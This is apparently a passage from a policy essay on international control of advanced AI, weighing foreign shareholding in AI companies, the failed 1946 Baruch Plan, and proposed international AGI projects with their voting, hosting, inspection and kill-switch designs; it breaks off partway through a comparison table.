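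### Foreign shareholders in the leading company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed giving foreigners a more lasting stake through a model called open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, and people and governments worldwide could buy the companies' shares. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign investors to sell.

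Bostrom argues that this is more realistic than creating a new international body, because property rights and company law already exist and have long been in use. It would also be more inclusive than an American state project, which would leave out the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. Share ownership is very unequal, but less so than an AGI project belonging equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Bostrom roughly estimates that global share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. The American project would score 0.96.

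If Chinese officials and business families owned part of the company, sabotaging it would cost them money, so they would have a reason to want it to succeed. They would also gain some say in what it built, but the company could give them a share of the profits with few votes. In one version of the proposal, an ordinary share carries one vote and a special share carries 1,000, and only founders and citizens of countries that accept common AI rules may be able to hold special shares.

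Suppose a company has 100 shares. Foreigners own 60 ordinary shares and Americans own 39, each with one vote, while an American founder owns a single special share with 1,000 votes. Foreigners would receive 60% of the profits but have only 60 of the 1,099 votes, or about 5%. The company would share its wealth widely without giving foreigners much influence.

Even a majority of votes might not help in a crisis, because the host government could overrule the shareholders. Foreign investors in Anthropic kept their claim on its profits during the June cut-off, but owning shares did not entitle them to use Fable 5. The United States went further when it entered the First World War in 1917, and its navy took over the stations of American Marconi, a British-controlled radio company. After the war, American officials encouraged General Electric to buy out the British interest, and the resulting company,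 RCA, limited foreign ownership to 20%.

Chinese investors have a more recent example in Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, and a Dutch court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The government suspended its order that November, after China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips. Wingtech owned the whole company, a far larger stake than any foreign investor could expect to hold in a leading American laboratory.

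Bostrom anticipates this problem and suggests ways to make a seizure harder. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its models abroad. It could also build its American data centres to run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval. If the centres needed approval from at least four of nine governments, no single government could shut them down, but any six could by withholding approval.

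These measures would give foreigners a real veto if they worked. But American engineers would have physical access to the machines and might be able to remove the lock, or run a copy of the model on other hardware. Data centres abroad would be harder for Washington to seize but could be easier for others to attack, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites showed. Every extra copy of a model would also be another target for spies.

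Bostrom does not expect owning shares to persuade rivals to give up their own projects. China might continue even if it had invested heavily and trusted Washington to respect its property, because the United States could still stop exporting the most advanced AI. He hopes that foreign ownership would make rivals' projects somewhat smaller or less urgent, and that it might do more if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous. That hope seems reasonable for countries that mainly fear missing out on the wealth. Shares offer much less to a government that fears for its survival, since dividends would be no use to Chinese leaders who had lost power.

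### The fear of a takeover

A rival has to judge the company, its government, and the chance that the second will take control of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that China thinks the company would use a decisive advantage against it with probability 0.1, and the US government with probability 0.6. If t is the chance of a takeover, then

q = 0.1 × (1 − t) + 0.6 × t

A rival that trusts the company completely could still act against it because of the chance of a takeover. If that chance is 20%, q is 0.2, the point at which covert sabotage broke even in the earlier base case. If it is 80%, q is 0.5, and an open cyber campaign also breaks even.

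The chance of a takeover probably rises with the company's lead. A government has little reason to seize a maker of chatbots, but it would find it hard to let a private company control a technology that could disable enemy missiles. It might not need to nationalise the company fully, because compulsory orders, officials inside the laboratory and control over who may use the models could achieve much the same result. A foreign government might not notice exactly when the company had lost its independence.

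A rival that expected the government to take over a company's laboratory might also prefer to sabotage it while the company was still independent. After a takeover, the government would probably guard the laboratory more closely, making sabotage less likely to work, and might treat an attack on it as an attack on the state. However, the government could then make promises about the laboratory that a company cannot.

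### When a company looks safer than a state

A company in the lead probably looks less threatening than a state would while its lead is small, several companies compete with it, and its home government has shown little interest in directing it. Customers and shareholders in friendly countries then have something to lose from a conflict, and nobody yet has the power to dominate those countries. For most of America's allies, these conditions mostly held until June 2026.

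A leading company looks worse to rival states when its systems could decide a war but no government has clearly accepted responsibility for them. Arms control treaties bind states, and a company can't normally join one or admit foreign inspectors against its government's wishes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 addresses this problem in space by making each state responsible for its companies' activities there and requiring it to supervise them. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a rival that had reached an agreement with Washington might still have to worry about what an American company would do.

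The war in Ukraine shows why a company's own restraint may not reassure a rival for long. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The refusal helped Russia, but it was one businessman's decision and he could have reversed it the next day. The following month a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

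## Why the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic energy

A leading AI company may not reassure a rival state, because the company's home government can take it over. An international body might be more reassuring. The closest historical test came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to hand the technology to a new authority linked to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union refused.

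### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. The committee turned to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their proposal, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

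The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If every country could run its own uranium plants, a government could prepare for a bomb under cover of legal work, and inspectors might not know enough to notice. The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium and do all the work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power stations on material the Authority supplied. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the Authority did not run would be illegal.

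The Authority would have spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. It would also have studied weapons, since it could not otherwise have recognised new ways of making them. In effect, an international body would have replaced the United States as the leading atomic power.

The United States would hand over its materials, plants and bombs in stages, but the consultants set no date for it to stop making bombs. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, they admitted that the plan would end the American monopoly sooner, but they considered this a modest sacrifice because they expected the monopoly to end anyway. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the rules, not on immediate punishment.

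### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and did not want merely to present other people's ideas. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for AI governance.

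The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) veto action against a country. Baruch's most disputed change was his demand, in a speech on 14 June, for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, with no veto to protect them. In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, he argued that there was little time for debate because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

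Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, and a Security Council veto could not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic importance. If so, Baruch's demand would have added very little security, and it gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse.

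### Each side wanted the other to go first

Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once an adequate system of control was working. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would arrange exchanges of information and see that countries kept the agreement, but the veto would still apply. When the Dutch delegate and others asked how such a ban could be made effective, Gromyko cited earlier conventions against poison gas, according to the press report *Soviet's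 Proposal* (Papers Past). Those conventions offered little reassurance, because the main one, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had no inspectors.

Both sides faced a commitment problem because each side's plan put the risk of a breakdown on the other. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet Union got its uranium. If Gromyko's had collapsed, the United States would already have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

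In July 1946 the United States also exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to see how warships would withstand them. The Navy had planned the tests before Truman appointed Baruch, so they were not meant as a reply to Gromyko. But the first came less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, and a writer in *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, said it had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. Gromyko flatly rejected the American plan in a closed meeting on 24 July, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), and the second bomb went off within a day.

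The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). By then Gromyko accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so the vote amounted to a defeat for the plan. Talks continued until November 1949.

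The ten votes are also weak evidence that other countries trusted the plan, because supporting international control carried little risk when everyone expected Moscow to stop it. Britain voted for the plan, and the following month a small group of its ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

### Votes, inspectors and the years in between

Moscow expected to be outvoted in any international authority. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that such a body would probably be American in practice. The Soviet Union had recently been outvoted in the Security Council. In August 1946 it asked the Council to discuss Allied troops stationed in countries that had not been enemies in the war. The United Nations yearbook records that when the Council voted in September on whether to put this on its agenda, only Poland sided with the Soviet Union,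 while seven members voted against and two abstained. Three years later Soviet diplomats were still calling the proposed authority an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable majority, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

The United States did have a majority at the UN, although it did not control it. France and Egypt abstained in September, and Brazil or the Netherlands could have had their own reasons to want limits on atomic weapons. But this would hardly have reassured the Soviet government, which expected to lose the important votes. Without a veto, a majority could have declared the Soviet Union a violator and authorised action against it, possibly while the United States still had bombs. Baruch's critics were right that the veto could not prevent a war, but it could stop the UN from approving one.

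Inspection threatened Moscow more directly. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the country, and openness might have weakened his hold on it. Inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were. American planners knew so little about Soviet territory in the late 1940s that they had great difficulty choosing targets, so secrecy helped protect the programme. In the earlier illustrative formula, inspection would have raised r, the chance that an American attack would work. Yet Washington could not safely give up its bombs without inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

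The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in which the historian David Holloway analyses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, describes a small shift in the Soviet position in the autumn of 1946, when the two men came to support inspection. Skobeltsyn had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. The change may have been mainly for show, since the Americans had been attacking Moscow over verification. Holloway cautions that the cables do not prove that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

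The third objection was to the transition, when the United States would still have bombs while other countries gave up the means of making them. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on producing weapons for most of the transition. Wallace made the same complaint in Washington. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium deposits and about the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn partway through and lost little.

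Even a fairly trusting government might have worried that the United States would pull out before destroying its bombs. For illustration, if the transition had four stages and Moscow saw a one-in-ten chance of American withdrawal at each, there would be a 34% chance that Moscow revealed its secrets and never saw the bombs destroyed. Congress, a new president or a crisis over Germany could have caused a withdrawal, whatever Truman intended. The Americans would have had an advantage even if every stage had gone to plan, since they had already built bombs and could probably have done so again faster than anyone else.

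### Why Moscow built a bomb and did not attack

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet agents had collected American secrets during the war, most famously from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. According to a study published by the Wilson Center, the programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, drew up requests for the information his scientists needed. His scientists also learned from the Smyth Report, the US government's published account of the wartime project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN vote, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

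The Soviet Union had good reasons not to attack the American programme. It had just lost more than 20 million people in the war, and it had no bombers that could destroy plants in Tennessee or Washington state and return. Sabotage was more feasible, since it had agents inside the project, but Stalin valued stolen designs more than a delay. He also believed he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with other forces.

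The American monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply to an atomic attack. By late 1945 Byrnes had found that the bomb did not make Soviet negotiators more accommodating. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin although the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Because the monopoly did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the Soviet Union could endure it for four years while racing to catch up.

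Some Americans openly discussed preventive war while their country led in atomic weapons. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the American military writer George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Several American generals also favoured using force before the monopoly ended. Truman's government did not, partly because the public was tired of war and officials expected the monopoly to last for years. But to Soviet leaders, Eliot's proposal would have made international control look like terms of surrender.

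### Whether a fairer plan could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how much the terms mattered, and some blame American diplomacy. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, criticised the negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. On this view, the United States might have done better by stopping bomb production at the start, keeping the veto and having both countries reveal their secrets at the same pace.

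Others think Stalin would have refused any terms. Their best evidence is that he began his bomb programme before any plan for international control existed. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

But Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin may therefore have wanted a bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. If so, a believable American offer to disarm might have changed his calculation, but he never received one. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, much as the Soviet government was. Moscow was responding to a plan that favoured the United States, so its refusal cannot show how it would have responded to an even-handed one.

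Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They doubt that better policymaking would have rescued international control, though more radical changes might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance in both atomic and conventional forces. This seems the better reading of the evidence. A fairer plan would have removed some of the Soviet objections, but Stalin would still have disliked inspectors and been confident that he could catch up, and the US military did not want to give up the bomb while it faced a much larger Soviet army in Europe.

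### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in how far the idea went. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world and made giving it up official policy. Even hard-headed officials supported this for a time, but much of that support disappeared once agreement required real concessions. Enthusiasm for an international AI project might similarly fade by the time governments had to hand over chips and models.

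AI is harder to control than atomic energy was, because private companies do most of the work, outsiders can detect nuclear tests more easily than progress inside a data centre, and AI is already worth a great deal commercially. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a level at which more capable AI stops being useful. The Soviet Union could restore much of its security by building a bomb, whereas a state that matched today's best AI might be behind again a few months later. That state would have more to gain from shared control than the Soviet Union did, but also more to lose if the leader cheated during the transition.

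Other differences are more hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe argued in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests conflict less. The first point still holds, but the second is less certain for the United States and China after years of chip controls.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted. The Soviet Union joined, but it had its own bombs by then, and the agency did not require it to give them up. Soviet membership shows that a rival may accept an international body once it has caught up, but it gives only limited support to the hope that such a body could replace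 the race.

In 1946 Moscow looked at who would win the votes in the proposed authority, who had to give something up first, and who would hold the bombs in the meantime. Calling the authority international did not settle those questions, and Beijing could ask them about an international AI laboratory. If China had to declare its data centres and hand over its chips while American companies kept their best models until the end, it would face the same kind of sequence Baruch proposed to the Soviet Union, even if the laboratory were in Geneva.

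## What would make an international AI project credible as neutral

China would have good reason to trust an international AI project only if it were credibly neutral, meaning that no single state could steer it or seize what it built. Soviet leaders thought the Baruch Plan lacked this neutrality. Yet states do let international organisations inspect their reactors, judge their trade disputes and patrol their borders. Political scientists have several explanations for this, and not all of them are encouraging for an AI project.

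### Why states accept some organisations

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) emphasises two properties of these organisations: centralisation, meaning a permanent staff does the work on all members' behalf, and independence, meaning the organisation can act within agreed limits without asking members each time. A government may accept some things from an independent organisation that it would refuse from another state. For example, a country may admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when it would never admit American ones. Abbott and Snidal call this "laundering", and it stops working once people think the organisation is a front for one of its members.

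Alexander Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) examines why powerful states take their military plans to the UN Security Council. It defines a neutral institution as one whose members have diverse preferences that roughly represent those of the wider world. Other governments learn much more about a powerful state's aims from a neutral body's approval than from the approval of a coalition of friends, because members of a neutral body who don't share those aims would have objected to an overreaching plan.

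For illustration, suppose a rival thinks a powerful state is equally likely to have limited or expansive aims. If a diverse council would approve 80% of limited plans and 20% of expansive ones, its approval should raise the rival's estimated chance of limited aims from 50% to 80%. If a coalition of the state's friends would approve 95% of limited plans and 80% of expansive ones, its approval should raise that estimate only to 54%.

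But a diverse council is also more likely to refuse approval, and a powerful state can then go ahead without it. Thompson notes that international organisations make it harder for such a state to abandon a commitment but typically can't prevent it. The United States, for example, invaded Iraq in 2003 without the UN Security Council's approval. A diverse council could therefore reveal what an AI leader wants today without ensuring that the leader keeps its commitments later.

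Randall Stone's work on informal power is the most worrying for an AI project. Stone (2011) explains how the United States can control the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with only 17% of the votes. Formal rules apply in ordinary times, but leading states take control informally when the stakes are high. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, describes this as an exchange over time in which weaker members get more formal power than their size would justify and, in return, let the strongest member take over temporarily when its interests are strongly affected.

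Weaker members of the IMF can tolerate this exchange because they get their influence back after each crisis. But if a state took temporary control of an AI project just as the project reached superintelligence, it might never have to give that control back. The strongest member would also care most about the outcome at that point, so the project would be least neutral just when the other members most needed it to be.

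Stone's theory suggests some remedies. Informal influence is easier to exert where officials have wide discretion than where judges have to justify decisions in legal terms. *Controlling Institutions* adds that states with attractive alternatives can't commit themselves to rules that hurt them on issues they feel strongly about. An American promise to obey an AI project's rules would therefore be more believable if American laboratories could not carry on without the project.

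### Three proposed AI projects

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy shares and join later. All members would agree to train frontier models only through the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan as a founder to make Chinese membership more likely. He also leaves out China, because he presumes the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. He concedes that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations would be, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. He describes the plan as work in progress and has since become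 more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. It suggests that the United States and China could champion the laboratory together, with an early promise that every other country could take part. Countries would ban training runs elsewhere above 10^24 computing operations, a limit that GPT-4 had probably already passed. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times higher. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss voting rules or whether governments would agree to the plan.

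The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines an international laboratory with MAIM. A new authority would gather most of the world's frontier computing into a few remote, closely watched sites. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which in 1952 put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a joint authority. A large enough minority of member states could vote to switch the computers off, and in an extreme case a single state could bomb them. France, Britain, the EU or any other willing group could start the project and then press the leading AI powers to join.

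The plans differ most in which countries would be members at the start. MacAskill begins with the United States and its allies because he thinks nothing else is feasible. MAGIC could begin with the two main rivals, and the multi-sovereign plan could begin with countries that trail both in AI. Those countries would be fairly neutral founders but would control little of the technology they wanted to govern.

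### What happened at INTELSAT

MacAskill's model is INTELSAT, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and mostly Western countries set up in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States started with about 61%, and the interim agreement guaranteed that its share would not fall below half. Comsat, an American company, represented the United States and also managed the system.

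European governments accepted these terms because only the Americans could build and launch such satellites, but they insisted on renegotiating within a few years. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, tied each country's investment to its use of the system, capped any member's vote at 40% and phased out Comsat's role as manager. As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s.

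The Soviet Union stayed out of INTELSAT until 1991, the year it collapsed. It made few international calls, so a voting system based on investment or use would have given it very little say. In 1968 it announced a rival organisation, Intersputnik, and nine communist countries signed the founding agreement in 1971. Each member had one vote, but the system ran on Soviet satellites, so the Soviet Union still had more power than the others.

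INTELSAT shows that a leading state will sometimes give up formal control of a valuable technology, but the reform satisfied existing members and did nothing to attract the main rival. Other states that distrusted an organisation have also set up their own. Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, note that developing countries thought the IMF and the World Bank were biased against them and created the UN Conference on Trade and Development, with mixed success. China's organisation in Shanghai could become a rival in AI, as Intersputnik was to INTELSAT. Unlike satellite networks, which could operate side by side without danger, two international projects to build superintelligence would be in a race.

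### Who belongs and who can say no

A project with too few members looks like an alliance, while one with too many may leak its secrets or be unable to make decisions. Hausenloy and colleagues would address this by letting almost every country join a ban on training outside the project, while admitting only carefully screened researchers to the most advanced work. That would protect the secrets, but most members would give up training their own AI for a project whose most advanced work they couldn't see.

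Narrow clubs sometimes become more inclusive. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) reviewed the later history of several celebrated international networks, including Interpol, and interviewed a dozen of their negotiators and staff. Many of the networks had admitted countries that disagreed with the original members and set up or expanded independent secretariats. If an AI club changed in the same way, China might eventually accept it, but only if the change came before the club had a decisive strategic advantage.

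A supermajority requirement can give little protection, as MacAskill's voting rules show. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that followed its rules and sell the remaining 23% in stages. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, since they would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders, including the United States, could together meet both conditions without any other country's vote.

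Together the founders would hold 67%, just over two-thirds. Even if China bought every share on sale and won over every country with reserved shares, it could not block a major decision. Companies could buy shares too, but would get no vote. If they bought the whole 23% on sale, the United States would cast 52 of the 77 remaining votes, which is also just over two-thirds. Only the other founders could then effectively check the United States, because four of them could block a major decision by refusing to agree.

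An ordinary veto would protect China better, but it could paralyse the project, as vetoes have often done to the Security Council. One solution is to make the project easier to stop than to start. The multi-sovereign plan proposes letting about 30% of members switch the computers off, which would be 12 countries in an organisation of 40 with equal votes. Both China and the United States could probably find 11 partners, so neither could use the project against the other for long. But a group of countries that were behind in AI could threaten to shut it down to win concessions on other issues.

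The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* recommends giving major powers special vetoes or senior posts to keep them in the organisation, along with exit clauses that penalise them for leaving. For an AI project, the penalty would need to take effect immediately, and a fine would not deter a state that expected to leave with superintelligence.

### Computers and chips

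The government that hosts a data centre can cut its power, send in troops or refuse entry to foreign staff. In 1988, the United States refused the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat a visa to address the United Nations in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a large city can't be moved within weeks, as that debate was.

MacAskill would put half the project's computing in the United States, partly to attract Washington and partly because American electricity is generally cheaper, and the rest in other founding countries. This arrangement is also close to what would happen anyway. In an article on middle powers, Forethought expects superintelligence to run on American data centres under American jurisdiction.

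Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore could not easily use the project to dominate other countries, but it also could not defend the project against a great power. It has so little spare land and electricity that it paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022. American warships also regularly use its naval base. Spreading the computers over several countries would make them harder to seize at once, but there would be more sites to guard.

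A host also needs a steady supply of chips, and a neutral project would have to buy them from countries that are not neutral. American companies design most of the best chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced ones. Europe had a similar problem with rockets in the 1970s. France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie but had to ask the United States to launch it. The Americans agreed on condition that it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT. Europe then developed its own rocket, Ariane.

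In MacAskill's plan, this dependence would help restrain the United States, because the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean founders could threaten to withhold chips or machines. China would have no such leverage, and its officials would probably notice that the same governments could cut them off too. The project could stockpile chips or buy some from China, but a stockpile would be outdated within a few years and Chinese chips are still weaker. Patell and Guest discuss building guarantees into the hardware to stop an AI from having certain capabilities, but these would reassure China only if it trusted the chipmakers.

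### Staff and model weights

International staff are supposed to serve the organisation and not their own governments, but a strong member can get an official it dislikes removed. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. Fixed terms and legal protection would help only if the courts could act before a dismissal took effect.

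Staff can also take secrets home. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He copied its centrifuge designs and used them in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Hausenloy and colleagues propose isolating research teams from one another, monitoring scientists' private lives and barring them from similar work after they leave. But if American officials ran the security checks, they could keep out most Chinese scientists without breaking any rule on membership. MacAskill's plan would have even less room for foreigners, since it would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose staff already work under American law.

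The project's most valuable possession would be its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. MacAskill wants to encrypt them so that at least two-thirds of the nine founders must agree before anyone can unlock them. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method that hides the decryption key as one value on a curve and gives each founder a different point on it. Any six points determine a curve of degree five, so any six founders can recover the key, while five can learn nothing about it.

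Splitting the key is mathematically secure, but the model still has to be unlocked to run. Its weights would then be in the memory of computers on some country's territory, where engineers with physical access might be able to copy them. The method is most reliable for models in storage, but a rival fears models in use more. In MacAskill's version, China would also hold no part of the key.

### Inspectors and the dispute over Iran

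A neutral project would have to check that no country was secretly training powerful AI outside it. Governments will suspect inspectors of spying, sometimes correctly. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN commission that was disarming Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications. Most of the commission's experts were on loan from governments. After the spying became public, the UN replaced the commission with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

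The IAEA has a stronger reputation, but its dispute with Iran shows how quickly a government can stop trusting an inspector. On 12 June 2025, the agency's 35-member board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Nineteen members voted in favour, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

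Iranian officials said the International Atomic Energy Agency had prepared the ground for Israel's attack in June 2025, and accused its director general, Rafael Grossi, of bias. During the war, Grossi said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. An Iranian spokesman replied that the statement came too late. Iran suspended cooperation in early July and the inspectors left. A September deal to let them return collapsed two months later.

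Iran had its own reasons to blame the International Atomic Energy Agency, since inspectors had found uranium traces that Iran could not explain. Israel had been planning its attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it. But the agency could not protect a country that had let inspectors in, and the attackers were two nuclear-armed states. *In Search of International Impartiality* (Mégret, 2015) observes that the more polarised an environment becomes, the harder it is to think of impartiality as possible. An AI inspectorate that worked well while the United States and China were on good terms could lose Beijing's trust in a crisis without having changed its methods.

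Part of the problem was that inspectors reported the facts, but a board of governments voted on what those facts meant. An AI project could leave that decision to judges chosen in advance by both sides. It could also promise to suspend inspections in any country that another member attacked, though a government with something to hide might welcome the suspension.

### Sharing the benefits and leaving the old order

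Countries that give up their own AI will want something in return, and a share of the profits may not be enough. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and lent $1 billion for its plant. Relations between Iran and France broke down after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. Iranian officials later cited Eurodif as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

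The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers benefits to countries that stay outside the project, as long as they don't train frontier models or attack members. They get part of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break these rules lose the benefits and all AI-related trade. But the project would decide who had broken them, and the founders could win that vote even if everyone else objected. The same vote that cut off China's AI-related trade could also end the promise about its sovereignty.

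Hausenloy and colleagues expect the project's first benefits to be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which it could share with all members at almost no extra cost. A country can't lose a medicine's formula once it has received it, so sharing discoveries would be more dependable than giving access to a model. It would not make the members equal in military power, though.

The transition may be the hardest part to make neutral, as it was in 1946, because the United States would start with a lead. MacAskill's treaty would be interim, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. INTELSAT also began with an interim agreement, and the United States made concessions in the permanent one because other countries had become more important to the system. With AGI, however, the leader might no longer need foreign workers, customers or suppliers.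 It would then have little reason to accept a smaller share, so other states would need to settle the permanent terms before then.

### If the host takes over

In 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mainly French and British. Britain, France and Israel invaded but withdrew under American pressure. Egypt, though far weaker than the owners, kept the canal and compensated the shareholders. Nobody could put similar pressure on the United States if it seized an AI project on its own soil.

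A credible design would therefore have to make seizure pointless in advance. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for all the data centres. He doubts that Washington would accept this and mentions a weaker version, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only that share. If the United States owned 52% of the chips, the others could destroy their 48%. The United States would still have its own chips and possibly a copy of the weights, which could be enough to run the most powerful AI system in the world.

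The United States might also reasonably bet that nobody would use a kill switch. A prime minister who did would destroy an asset worth hundreds of billions of dollars and start a quarrel with the country's main ally, perhaps on ambiguous evidence that a seizure had begun. The threat of a shutdown would be more believable with Bostrom's data centres, because nobody would have to act to stop the project. The data centres would stop unless enough governments kept approving their use.

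### Two designs seen from Beijing

The table scores two designs as a Chinese official might, giving 0 for a failed test, 1 if it is partly met and 2 if it is largely met. The scores are rough judgments. The first design is MacAskill's coalition, assuming China joins as an ordinary member. The second is a joint consortium that fills in details Hausenloy and colleagues leave open. The United States and China would both be founders. Both would have to agree to start a training run, and either could stop one. The computers would be in three countries allied to neither founder, and unlocking a model would require both an American and a Chinese key.

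| Test | Coalition | Joint consortium | Main reason for the difference or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1 | 2 | China joins the coalition late and on terms others wrote |
| Votes and vetoes | 0 | 2 | The coalition's founders can always outvote China |
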